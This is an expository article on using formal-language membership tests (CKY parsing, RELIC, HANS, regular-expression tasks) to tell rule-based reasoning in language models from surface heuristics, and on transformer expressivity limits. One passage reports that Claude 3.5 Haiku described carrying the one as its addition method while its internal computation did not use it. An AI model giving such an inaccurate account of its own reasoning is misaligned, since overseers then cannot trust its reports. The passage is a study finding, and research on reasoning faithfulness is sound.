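# Formal language recognition as a test of whether language models reason or rely on surface heuristics

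## Grammars, strings and the membership question

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, defined by exact rules. A membership test checks whether a given string belongs to a given language. Compilers perform a version of this test when they check that a program is well formed. More recently, researchers have begun giving membership tests to language models to find out whether a model that answers correctly has applied the rules of the language or relied on some surface feature of the string that tends to go along with the right answer.

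In one such test, *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of rewriting rules and a string, and asked whether the rules could generate the string. An ordinary program can compute the right answer, so nobody has to judge the model's reply. This is an advantage over tests built on human languages, such as an earlier design in which a model reads a description of a language with little written material and then translates into it. Petty and colleagues point out that such translations are hard to check. Another advantage is that every string is either in a formal language or outside it, but whether a sentence counts as English often depends on context, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*.

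New problems are also easy to generate. A grammar with a start symbol and ten other placeholder symbols can draw on 1,100 possible rules of the kind Petty and colleagues use to combine symbols, and there are more than 10⁴² ways to pick twenty of them. A newly drawn problem has therefore almost certainly never appeared in a model's training text. The general method for solving such problems may well have appeared there, which is a separate concern. The experimenter can also make problems harder by lengthening the string or adding rules, and has a good estimate of how much extra work an exact method will then need, whereas nobody can work out in advance how many steps a riddle or a legal question should take.

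### Alphabets, languages and automata

*Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) defines an alphabet as a finite set of indivisible symbols, a string as a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language as any set of strings over the alphabet, without reference to meaning. For example, the alphabet {a, b} has sixteen strings of length four. Only one of them, aabb, belongs to the language aⁿbⁿ, in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

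A recogniser is a function that takes any string and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) says that a recogniser recognises a language only if it returns 1 for every string in the language and 0 for every string outside it, so a single wrong answer disqualifies it. Tests of language models apply a much weaker standard, because they report the percentage of correct answers on a finite sample. A function that always returns 0 is right about fifteen of the sixteen strings above but does not recognise the language.

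The simplest recogniser is the finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states and reads the string once, from left to right. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Three states are enough to recognise "any number of a's, then any number of b's". The automaton starts in an accepting state and stays there while it reads a's. The first b moves it to a second accepting state, where it stays while it reads b's. If an a follows a b, the automaton moves to a rejecting state and stays there for the rest of the string.

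No finite automaton recognises aⁿbⁿ, because it would have to keep count of any number of a's with a fixed number of states. Suppose an automaton with k states did recognise it. There are k + 1 strings in the list a, aa, aaa and so on, up to k + 1 a's, so two of them, say i a's and j a's, must leave the automaton in the same state. Whatever follows, it then gives the same result for both. Since it accepts i a's followed by i b's, it also accepts j a's followed by i b's, which is not in the language.

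This argument holds only if strings can be arbitrarily long. Fitch and Friederici note that, in experiments on people and animals, proofs that rely on infinity do not strictly apply, because a brain is finite and works in finite time. The same limitation applies to language models. If no test string has more than 50 symbols, only 25 strings of the form aⁿbⁿ can occur, and a large enough finite automaton could get all of them right.

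### Grammars and the Chomsky hierarchy

Languages like aⁿbⁿ need a richer description. A grammar is a list of rewriting rules that use two kinds of symbols. Terminals are the letters of the alphabet, which appear in finished strings. Nonterminals are placeholders, usually capital letters, which the rules replace until only terminals remain. Rewriting always begins with a nonterminal called the start symbol, usually S.

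Chomsky (1959), in *On certain formal properties of grammars*, tightened the restrictions on grammars step by step and showed that each tighter restriction leaves a strictly smaller class of languages. The resulting ladder, the Chomsky hierarchy, has four levels:

| Level | Form of the rules | Matching machine | Example language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A nonterminal becomes one terminal, or one terminal followed by one nonterminal | Finite automaton | One or more a's |
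| Context-free | A nonterminal becomes any sequence of symbols, whatever surrounds it | Pushdown automaton: a finite automaton with a stack | n a's, then n b's |
| Context-sensitive | A nonterminal becomes a non-empty sequence, possibly only between certain neighbours | Linear-bounded automaton: a Turing machine whose memory grows only in proportion to the input | n a's, then n b's, then n c's |
| Recursively enumerable | Any non-empty sequence of symbols becomes any other sequence | Turing machine: the standard model of a general-purpose computer, with unlimited memory | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

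A stack is a memory that gives back only the item most recently put on it, like a pile of cafeteria trays. A machine with a stack can recognize aⁿbⁿ by adding an item for each a, removing one for each b, and accepting if the stack empties exactly when the string ends. At the top level, a Turing machine will eventually accept every string that belongs to the language, but it may run forever on a string that does not, so for some of these languages no procedure can correctly decide membership for every string. Petty and colleagues work at the context-free level, whose nested structures resemble those of program code and human sentences.

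### One grammar, worked through

Two context-free rules are enough to generate aⁿbⁿ: S → a S b and S → a b. The usual algorithm for testing membership, however, wants its grammar in Chomsky normal form, where each rule turns a nonterminal into either exactly two nonterminals or exactly one terminal. (Some definitions, including the one Jerad and colleagues give, also let S produce the empty string.) Every context-free grammar has an equivalent in this form, apart from the question of the empty string, and Jurafsky and Martin describe a mechanical recipe for finding it. Here the recipe takes two steps. First, new nonterminals A and B stand in for the letters, which gives S → A S B and S → A B along with A → a and B → b. Then, since S → A S B still has three symbols on the right, a new nonterminal C takes over the last two. The finished grammar has five rules:

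- S → A B
- S → A C
- C → S B
- A → a
- B → b

Using S → A C and then C → S B puts one more a in front of an S and one more b behind it. S → A B ends the process. So the grammar generates only ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on.

A derivation is the sequence of rewritings that leads from S to a string. For aabb it can run as follows:

S ⇒ A C ⇒ a C ⇒ a S B ⇒ a A B B ⇒ a a B B ⇒ a a b B ⇒ a a b b

A parse tree holds the same information except for the order of the steps. The root is S, which branches into A and C. A leads to the first a. C branches into a smaller S, which covers the middle ab, and a B, which leads to the last b.

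Those seven steps are quick to check, but finding a derivation is harder when the grammar has hundreds of rules. Showing that no derivation exists is harder still, because a failed search is proof only if the search was complete. The CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, makes the search complete by working upwards from the string. It records in a table which nonterminals can generate each substring, starting with single letters and moving on to longer substrings. It works out the entry for each longer substring from the entries for shorter ones.

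We can identify each substring of aabb by numbering the gaps between the letters: 0 a 1 a 2 b 3 b 4. The substring from 1 to 3 is the "ab" in the middle. In the chart below, the row is where a substring starts and the column is where it ends. A dash means that no nonterminal generates the substring.

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | A | – | – | **S** |
| from 1 | | A | S | C |
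| from 2 | | | B | – |
| from 3 | | | | B |

The rules A → a and B → b fill the diagonal. Among the substrings of length two, the one from 0 to 2 gives A A and the one from 2 to 4 gives B B, and no rule has either pair on its right-hand side. The substring from 1 to 3 gives A B, so the rule S → A B puts an S in that cell.

A substring of length three can be split in two places. For aab, from 0 to 3, splitting at 1 gives A and S, which no rule combines, and splitting at 2 gives an empty cell and B, so the cell for aab stays empty. For abb, from 1 to 4, splitting at 3 gives S and B, and the rule C → S B puts C in the cell. For the whole string, from 0 to 4, splitting at 1 gives A and C, and the rule S → A C puts S in the top right corner. S is the start symbol, so the grammar generates the string and the algorithm accepts it.

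Now take abab, which has the same letters in a different order:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | A | S | – | **–** |
| from 1 | | B | – | – |
| from 2 | | | A | S |
| from 3 | | | | B |

Both halves of the string abab are ab, so each gets an S. The substring aba splits into A and an empty cell, or into S and A. The substring bab splits into B and S, or into an empty cell and B. No rule matches any of these pairs, so the cells for both substrings stay empty. The whole string splits into A and an empty cell, S and S, or an empty cell and B, and the grammar has no rule with S S on the right. The corner cell, which represents the whole string, therefore stays empty, and the algorithm rejects the string. Because the chart covers every way of splitting the string, this proves that the grammar cannot generate it. A check only for equal numbers of a's and b's, an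 initial a and a final b would have accepted it.

### Why the work grows with the cube of the length

A string of length n has n(n + 1)/2 substrings to fill in, and a substring of length m can split in m − 1 places, so the whole chart has (n³ − n)/6 splits. That is 10 splits for a string of four letters, 84 for eight and 680 for sixteen, so each doubling of the length multiplies the work by about eight. At every split the algorithm tries every rule that has two nonterminals on the right. The example grammar has three such rules, so aabb and abab take 30 checks each. Total work therefore grows as the number of rules times the cube of the length. For 500 two-nonterminal rules and a string of 50 symbols, roughly the upper limits in *RELIC*, that is about 10.4 million checks. A laptop can do these quickly, but writing them out one by one would take a long time.

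The table still saves a lot of work. In *Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication*, Lee mentions the grammar S → S S, S → a, under which the number of parse trees grows exponentially with the length of the string. A string of twenty a's has 1,767,263,190 parse trees. CKY goes through only 1,330 splits for that string, because it records once that S generates a given substring and never revisits the different ways S can generate it.

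In theory, context-free parsing can be done in less than cubic time. Valiant showed in 1975 that it reduces to multiplying Boolean matrices (tables of zeros and ones), for which faster methods exist, though most are too cumbersome for practical use. Conversely, Lee proved that any parser whose running time grows in proportion to grammar size, and more slowly than the cube of string length by some fixed power, would yield a matrix multiplication method that is also faster than cubic. Decades of work on matrix multiplication have produced few such methods that are fast in practice, so the cubic cost is probably not specific to CKY.

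The algorithm as described is only a recogniser, which outputs yes or no. It becomes a parser, which outputs the tree, if each entry is stored with the two smaller entries it came from. Lee observes that recognition and parsing are almost equivalent in theory, and knew of no context-free recognition algorithm that does not also compute parse information. A yes-or-no answer is interesting as a test partly because the known exact methods all work out the string's structure to reach it. But a language model can score well on a sample of strings without having a method that is right for every string.

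### Three versions of the task

Experiments with language models differ in the information they give the model, and results from one setup do not necessarily apply to another.

In the fixed-language version, only the string changes. A recogniser can have the rules built in, so its running time depends only on the length of the string. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (2025) gives the standard figures: time proportional to the length for a language given as a (deterministic) finite automaton, and more for context-free languages, where the best algorithms are based on matrix multiplication. Compilers, for example, check many programs against one grammar. Lee notes that the programs are typically far longer than the grammar, which is why textbooks often leave grammar size out of the formula for running time.

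When the grammar is part of the input, its size also affects the running time. *Complexity of decision problems for hyperedge replacement grammars* (Pshenitsyn, 2025) calls this the uniform membership problem: given a grammar G and a string w, does G generate w? A recogniser for this problem must handle any grammar, which can make the problem much harder. For multiple context-free grammars, a formalism somewhat more powerful than context-free grammars, every individual language has a recogniser that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the string's length), yet Pshenitsyn lists the uniform problem among those that take exponential time in the worst case. For context-free grammars, grammar size only multiplies the running time, but it may be a larger factor than string length. Lee cites a grammar with 22,773 rules for a subset of English, where sentences rarely exceed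 a hundred words.

In inference, the solver sees example strings but no grammar, and has to work out the language behind them. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, writes that inference is widely regarded as the hardest of the standard uses of a grammar, the others being recognition and the generation of strings. It is hard because the same examples can fit many languages. The strings ab, aabb and aaabbb fit aⁿbⁿ, but they also fit "any a's, then any b's", "equal numbers of a's and b's in any order", and the language that consists of only those three strings. Examples of strings outside the language help, but no finite number of them leaves only one candidate.

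Most of the language models in these experiments are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, in which each position can draw on information from other positions. In fixed-language experiments, researchers typically train a small transformer on strings from one language and then test it on new strings. This combines two of the tasks, because the network has to recognise strings in a language that training had to infer from examples, and the inferred language may be a wrong one that also fits those examples. In experiments with the grammar in the prompt, researchers give a general-purpose model rules it has never seen, without training it on them.

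A general-purpose model can also write a chain of thought, which is text before its final answer where it can try rules and note intermediate results. Researchers usually measure test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer, by counting the tokens it generates. A model that wrote out every rule check in the CKY chart would write 30 checks for aabb and 62,475 for a 50-letter string under the same five rules.

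## What separates applying the rules from using a heuristic

A model can classify a 50-letter string correctly without making any of those 62,475 checks. Its answer doesn't show whether it used a quicker method that is just as reliable or only noticed that the string starts with an a and ends with a b.

A rule-based strategy finds a derivation of the string or establishes that none exists. It gives the right answer for every string if the solver makes no mistakes. A heuristic tests a feature of the string or the grammar that correlates with membership but does not determine it, so its accuracy can be high on one set of strings and completely different on another. In models' written answers, Petty and colleagues found heuristics based on features such as the length of the string and the number of different ways to derive a single symbol.

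Some wrong answers come from mistakes in carrying out a sound procedure. Petty and colleagues describe a case from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It started parsing the string with the rules and correctly matched the first symbol, t75, using S → NT97 NT1 and NT97 → t75. It then worked out that NT1 can become t1, and rejected the string because the next symbol was t104 instead. But NT1 might have led to t104 through other rules, and S might have started with a different rule. This looks like an execution error, but the distinction isn't sharp, because a model that always stopped after trying one or two rules would be using a heuristic.

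A model can answer without applying the grammar, either by guessing, which ignores the string, or by recalling what it knows about the language. The language aⁿbⁿ is common in textbooks, so a model may recognise it and answer from memory. *Language Generation* (2025), a paper on how many examples a learner needs, defines aⁿbⁿ so that n can be zero, which puts the empty string in the language. The five-rule grammar worked through earlier does not generate the empty string, so a model relying on memory could wrongly accept it.

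A model may also write a parser as code. If it can run the code, a correct answer is evidence that it can write a parser, because the computer does the searching. A model that can't run the code still has to find the answer another way.

Changing a single rule can reveal when a model is recalling a familiar language instead of applying the grammar. If B → a replaces B → b in the example grammar, it generates aa, aaaa, aaaaaa and so on. CKY handles the new grammar without alteration, but a model that still recalls aⁿbⁿ will accept ab and reject aa.

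### Cases that strain the definitions

Consider two quick checks for the original grammar. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and so wrongly accepts abab. The other accepts a string if no b comes before an a, and so wrongly accepts aab. Here is how many mistakes each would make on every possible string of length 4 and length 20, where each length has just one string in the language:

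| Check | Mistakes on the 16 strings of length 4 | Mistakes on the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 5 | 184,755 |
| No b before an a | 4 | 20 |
| Both checks together | 0 | 0 |
| Reject everything | 1 | 1 |

Balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on strings inside and outside the language, lowers the score for "reject everything" to 50%, but accepting any string with no b before an a still scores above 99.99% at length 20.

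Together, the two checks correctly classify every non-empty string. If no b comes before an a, the string is some number of a's followed by some number of b's, and if the numbers match, the grammar generates it. Two heuristics can therefore form an exact procedure that doesn't require a parse tree.

Whether that procedure is rule-based depends on how the solver arrived at it. A solver that worked out from the rules that the grammar generates exactly these strings has, in effect, a proof that a derivation exists, and could write the derivation down on request. If the solver instead took the checks from elsewhere, it has an exact test for a language that happens to be the right one. Both solvers give the same answer for every string, and their answers could differ only if the grammar changed.

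Similarly, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one artificial neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180, others respond to other patterns in the numbers, and the correct answer, 158, gets the highest total score. This method usually works but is not guaranteed to. By contrast, *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition circuit that computes the remainders of a sum on division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainder on division by 10 is 4, which fits 4, 14 and 24 equally well, but enough remainders together leave only one possible answer within a given range. Partial tests can therefore combine into either an approximate method or an exact one, so finding them inside a network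 does not show which kind of method it uses.

A procedure can also be exact up to a limit. For example, a finite automaton with 52 states can correctly classify every string of up to 50 letters by counting up to 25 a's and then counting the b's back down. The shortest string it gets wrong is 26 a's followed by 26 b's, which it rejects. By the definition above, it is not a rule-based strategy for this grammar, because it fails on some strings. CKY on a real computer also fails once the chart fills the memory, but the same program can handle longer strings with more memory, while the automaton would need new states and transitions for every extra level of nesting.

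Some checks can only justify rejecting a string. Every string in the example language has even length, so a model that rejects aab because it has three letters has given a valid argument. A model that accepts abab because it has four letters is using the same feature as a heuristic, because even length doesn't prove that a string belongs. The length check is sound (it never rejects a string that belongs) but incomplete, because it lets through many strings that don't. The two checks in the table are also sound as reasons to reject. A search for a derivation that stops early can only justify accepting a string, because there may be a derivation it didn't reach.

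### Right for the wrong reasons

In one example from Petty and colleagues, the same small DeepSeek model reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. It took its task to be checking whether the string contained the symbol t27, saw that it did not, and answered no. The string was indeed outside the language, but t27 did not appear anywhere in the grammar, so its presence would have been a reason to reject the string, not to accept it.

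*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed how to test systematically for heuristics in models that decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right just by checking that all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. The researchers suspected three such heuristics, by which a model might assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete phrase in its parse tree. The standard training set, MNLI, did little to discourage them. It had 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradicted it.

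McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, in which the heuristics fail on half the examples. All four models they tried scored well on the ordinary MNLI test, and BERT, then the state of the art, scored about 84%. On HANS, the models were almost always right when the heuristics gave the right answer. When the heuristics gave the wrong one, most scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Human volunteers were about equally accurate on the two kinds of example (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone does not explain the models' drop in accuracy.

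Scoring far below chance is much more informative than scoring at chance, because it means something is pushing the model towards the wrong answer. But BERT got 39% on one type of word-overlap example and 0% on another, so a low score does not show that the model follows one simple heuristic throughout. Most of the models did very well on HANS after the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, so low scores also do not show that the models were incapable of anything better. When the researchers left some types out of the added examples, BERT sometimes failed on those types, so it may have learned narrower heuristics in place of the broad ones.

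Membership tests should include strings that a suspected heuristic and the grammar classify differently. For example, abab satisfies "equal numbers" and aab satisfies "no b before an a", but the grammar rejects both.

A model can also score well on average without having mastered particular sets of rules. *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) proposed recognition as a formal model of following instructions. The instructions were regular expressions, a compact notation for the languages that finite automata recognise. For example, a\*b means "any number of a's, then one b". Given an expression and a string, a model had to say whether they matched. This task has the essential features of an instruction in English (a task description, an input and a result) without the ambiguity. Petty and colleagues later extended the idea to context-free grammars.

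Finlayson and colleagues trained ByT5-Large, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, on 1,000 expressions with 20 strings each, and tested it on 500 expressions for languages that it had not seen. Averaged over expressions, accuracy was 97.1%. But the researchers also counted the expressions that the model had actually learned to interpret:

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean accuracy | Expressions with at least 90% right | Expressions with 100% right |
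|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set | Ordinary set | 97.1% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| Hard set | Hard set | 88.9% | 65.6% | 15.2% |
| Ordinary set | Hard set | 77.2% | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Hard set | Ordinary set | 66.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% |

The right-hand column is closest to the definition of a rule-based strategy, since a model that followed the rules without slips would get every string right. But a perfect score covers about 200 strings per expression on average, out of 65,535 possible strings of up to 15 letters. The bottom row is the strongest evidence against rule-following, because the training set of hard expressions used the same few operators as the ordinary set, so a model that had learned what the operators mean should have coped with both.

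Finlayson and colleagues built the hard set from features associated with errors in the ordinary set. The model did worse on languages that involve counting in cycles, such as tracking whether a number is odd or even. It learned 71.9% of these to the 90% standard, compared with 91.9% of the rest. It also did worse on languages with more than 64 strings of up to 14 letters, learning 57.5% of them to that standard, compared with 95.1% of smaller ones. The researchers speculate that trivial patterns approximate large languages less well than small ones.

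### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Heuristics like these are often called shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes, so it does well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than random guessing when the arrangement changes. A heuristic that scores well because of how the experimenter sampled the strings is a distributional shortcut in this sense.

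Geirhos and colleagues point out that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people usually can't write it down for complex problems. In a membership test, the grammar determines the right answer for every string.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), a shortcut is a computation that gives exactly the same result as a finite automaton in far fewer sequential steps, which is quite different from a surface heuristic. For example, to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, an automaton reads the string symbol by symbol and switches between two states at every 1. A transformer can instead add up all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. A method that works for any finite automaton is to treat each symbol as a table that gives the next state for every current state, then repeatedly merge neighbouring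 tables in pairs until one remains. A string of 64 symbols takes six rounds of merging, while the automaton takes 64 steps.

A network that uses a parallel shortcut of this kind is still applying the rules rather than using a heuristic, even though it does not process the string in order, just as someone who adds a column of figures in a convenient order is still doing addition.

One network can still combine the two kinds of shortcut, as Liu and colleagues point out. In a random string of 100 binary digits, the number of 1s is nearly always between 35 and 65. A network that learns to count the 1s may learn to tell odd totals from even ones only for the totals it sees in training. It is then exact on typical strings but unreliable on a string with ninety 1s. Liu and colleagues also observed this failure in trained networks.

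### Answers, strategies and computations

"The model applies the rules" can mean that its answers are right, that the strategy it describes is sound, or that its internal computation carries out a sound strategy, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

A score against a computed answer key is enough to support a claim about a model's answers, if the claim is limited to strings like those in the sample. A claim about the model's strategy also requires its written reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a chain of reasoning valid if each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with each other and with the conclusion. A program can easily check this for a derivation. If the model rejects a string, the program would have to check that the search for a derivation was complete.

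A language model's written reasoning may be valid but have little to do with how the model got its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model instead described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school.

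That explanation came after the answer, so the case is weaker evidence about a chain of thought. When a model writes out its steps first, it processes them as it continues, so they can be part of the computation, though they don't have to be. Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and suggest changing a step that should matter to see whether the answer changes accordingly. They cite earlier experiments in which truncating the reasoning or inserting errors often left the answer unchanged.

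The most direct evidence comes from interventions inside the network. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one component with its activity on an unrelated sum such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers shifted. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, they identified a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the sums it got right. They matched 91% of the most important neurons in the middle and later layers to recognisable numerical patterns. This is good evidence for a bag of heuristics because the researchers changed parts of the model and measured the effect. But these prompts had only four tokens and no written working. Anthropic reports that analysing a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, so analysing a long chain of thought about a large grammar would take much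 more work.

A model can also meet a more demanding standard and fail a simpler one. The model that gave up on t104 had a sound plan but answered incorrectly, while the one that looked for t27 answered correctly without a sound plan.

### Whether running a known algorithm is reasoning

If a model correctly applies CKY to a grammar it has never seen, it is unclear whether the model is reasoning or just following a well-practised routine, because the method is standard in parsing textbooks.

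Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on intermediate results. Looking for a derivation by trial and error fits this definition very well, because the solver tries a rule, checks what remains to be derived, backs up if it gets stuck and stops when it succeeds. CKY fits much less well, because it goes through the same ten splits in the same order for any string of four letters and stops when the chart is full. By this definition, a model that found a derivation by trial and error would have a better claim to be reasoning than one that used CKY, the more dependable method. The definition seems to capture flexibility, which is different from using rules correctly.

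*Language and Thought* (2025), a philosophical essay, sets a more modest standard for reasoning, which is to regularly make reasonably good inferences across many of the domains in which people reason, by means that go beyond memorisation. Tests on new grammars could provide evidence from one such domain. There is also some evidence that using a known method differs from recalling an answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimated which training documents influenced two models' answers. Mostly different documents influenced the answer to each factual question. When the models answered simple mathematical questions of the same type, the same documents tended to be influential, and many of them demonstrated a method with formulae or code.

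Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes a system that produces programs for new tasks from the programs themselves. A parser is one of these programs, so running it well would show skill, and the intelligence would lie with whoever devised it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence consists entirely of learning new skills efficiently. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) adds that language models remember so much that recall can look like understanding, or even like applying what they know. Nwadike and colleagues similarly worry that a model may have to reason about a fourth school mathematics problem after seeing three, but may complete the next one by habit after seeing 10,000.

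The worry about practice matters more here than Chollet's distinction, because habits may fail on an unusual grammar and an experimenter can test for that. Chollet's distinction concerns where a method came from, which doesn't settle whether someone is applying rules. A tax clerk who learned long division at school is still applying the tax code. Petty and colleagues accept that success on their test would show that a model can apply known solutions to new grammars, but not that it could have invented those solutions.

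## What transformers can recognise in principle

A wrong answer is evidence that a model relied on a heuristic only if the model could have computed the right answer. An eight-digit calculator gets one third slightly wrong because it runs out of digits, not because it uses a heuristic. Similarly, if no choice of weights lets a transformer recognise a language, it will misclassify some strings however well it is trained.

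Theorists study expressivity, meaning what a transformer could recognise with the best possible weights. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys the proofs on this question. The proofs allow strings of any length. Real models have a length limit, but Strobl and colleagues point out that this limit keeps growing and that at least one predicted difficulty already appears in strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

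### Circuits and complexity classes

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so an 80-layer model applies the same 80 layers whether its input has ten symbols or ten thousand. Each layer works on all positions at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, therefore prefer to compare transformers with Boolean circuits rather than with the step-by-step machines of the Chomsky hierarchy. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a single yes-or-no value from its yes-or-no inputs. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of sequential steps it takes if gates can work in parallel.

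The classes below group problems by the depth of the circuits that solve them. In the first four, the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the length of the input.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to AND and OR | Is every symbol a 1? |
| TC0 | Fixed | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s odd? |
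| NC1 | Grows with the logarithm of the length | AND and OR with two inputs, and NOT | Does a given finite automaton accept? |
| AC1 | Grows with the logarithm of the length | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to AND and OR | Does a given context-free language contain the string? |
| P | No limit | Any computation that takes polynomial time | What does a given circuit output? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Majority gates let a circuit count. If a string has k 1s, one layer of these gates can test whether k is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. Adding the results with alternating signs gives 1 if k is odd and 0 if it is even. For three 1s, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Theorists have proved that no AC0 circuits can compute this parity for every length.

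Theorists have not proved that the larger classes differ. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question, although most theorists expect that it doesn't. Many of the limits on transformers are therefore conditional on two classes being different. They typically concern a problem that is complete for some class, meaning that it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates easily into it. If a TC0 circuit could solve an NC1-complete problem, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

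### Parity and nested brackets

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved early limits on transformers' ability to recognise two languages. One is parity, the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. The other, 2Dyck, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, so it contains ([]) but not ([)].

Both proofs concern attention, the mechanism by which each position in a transformer scores the positions it can draw on and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their contents. Real models use soft attention, which gives each of those positions some weight. Hard attention, a simplification that makes proofs easier, gives all the weight to the position with the highest score.

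For hard attention, Hahn takes any transformer that supposedly computes parity and constructs strings that it gets wrong. Hahn sets a few input symbols to values that score so highly that the first layer's attention never reaches most of the others. Each first-layer output then depends on only a few of the symbols that are still free. Repeating this for every layer leaves most of the string free, but the final answer depends on a fixed number of symbols, however long the string is. Flipping any other free symbol changes the parity but not the answer. For brackets, Hahn starts by setting the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")", so that the middle still determines whether the whole string is balanced.

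This argument doesn't work for aⁿbⁿ, because a single a in the second half puts a string outside the language. Hahn describes a hard-attention transformer that recognises the language. One head finds the length of the string, and the model then rejects the string if it finds a b in the first half or an a in the second.

For soft attention, Hahn proved only that changing one symbol in a string of n symbols changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n. Two strings that differ in one symbol always have opposite parity, so as strings get longer, the model has to give opposite answers from nearly identical outputs. Its confidence therefore falls towards 50%, although it could still be right every time.

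### How the assumptions change the result

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer soft-attention transformer that always correctly determines whether the number of 1s in a string, k, is odd or even. In the first layer, each position averages over the whole string to get the proportion of 1s, then compares its position number with k. Only position k gets a mark. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The difference between the two heads is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

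Chiang and Cholak ran this network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes. But its margins are tiny, as Hahn's result requires. By their formula, a string of 99 digits with an odd number of 1s gets a probability of at most about 0.50005.

Chiang and Cholak could also make the network confident by using layer normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread and can magnify a tiny margin into a large one. This works at every length only if the rescaling is exact. All the implementations that they knew of add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and with that constant the confidence still fades on long strings.

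Strobl and colleagues use these details to explain why one paper seems to prove impossible what another one builds:

| Attention | What the transformer must achieve | Possible for parity? | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The right answer for every string | No | Hahn |
| Soft, with the small constant | Confidence that does not fade with length | No | Hahn |
| Soft | The right answer, by any margin | Yes | Chiang and Cholak |
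| Soft, with exact layer normalisation | The right answer with high confidence | Yes | Chiang and Cholak |

What a transformer can recognise also depends on its numerical precision. An average over n symbols gives each a weight of 1/n. If the network stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, this weight rounds to zero once the string is long enough, and the network can no longer count. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed precision confines transformers to AC0, so they cannot recognise parity. Unlimited precision is too generous an assumption, because a single number could then encode an entire string. The usual compromise is to let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the string's length, so a string of a million symbols gets a small multiple of twenty bits. That is enough to store a position or a count, and it puts soft-attention transformers inside TC0.

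A language's level in the Chomsky hierarchy does not determine whether it is in TC0. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each symbol of an alphabet stands for one way of rearranging them. A string belongs to the language if its rearrangements, applied in sequence, return the cups to their original order. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, recognises this language, so it is regular, the lowest level of the hierarchy. But it is also NC1-complete, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can recognise it unless TC0 equals NC1. The language of correctly nested brackets is context-free, one level higher, but Jerad and colleagues cite a proof that such transformers can recognise it with any number of bracket types.

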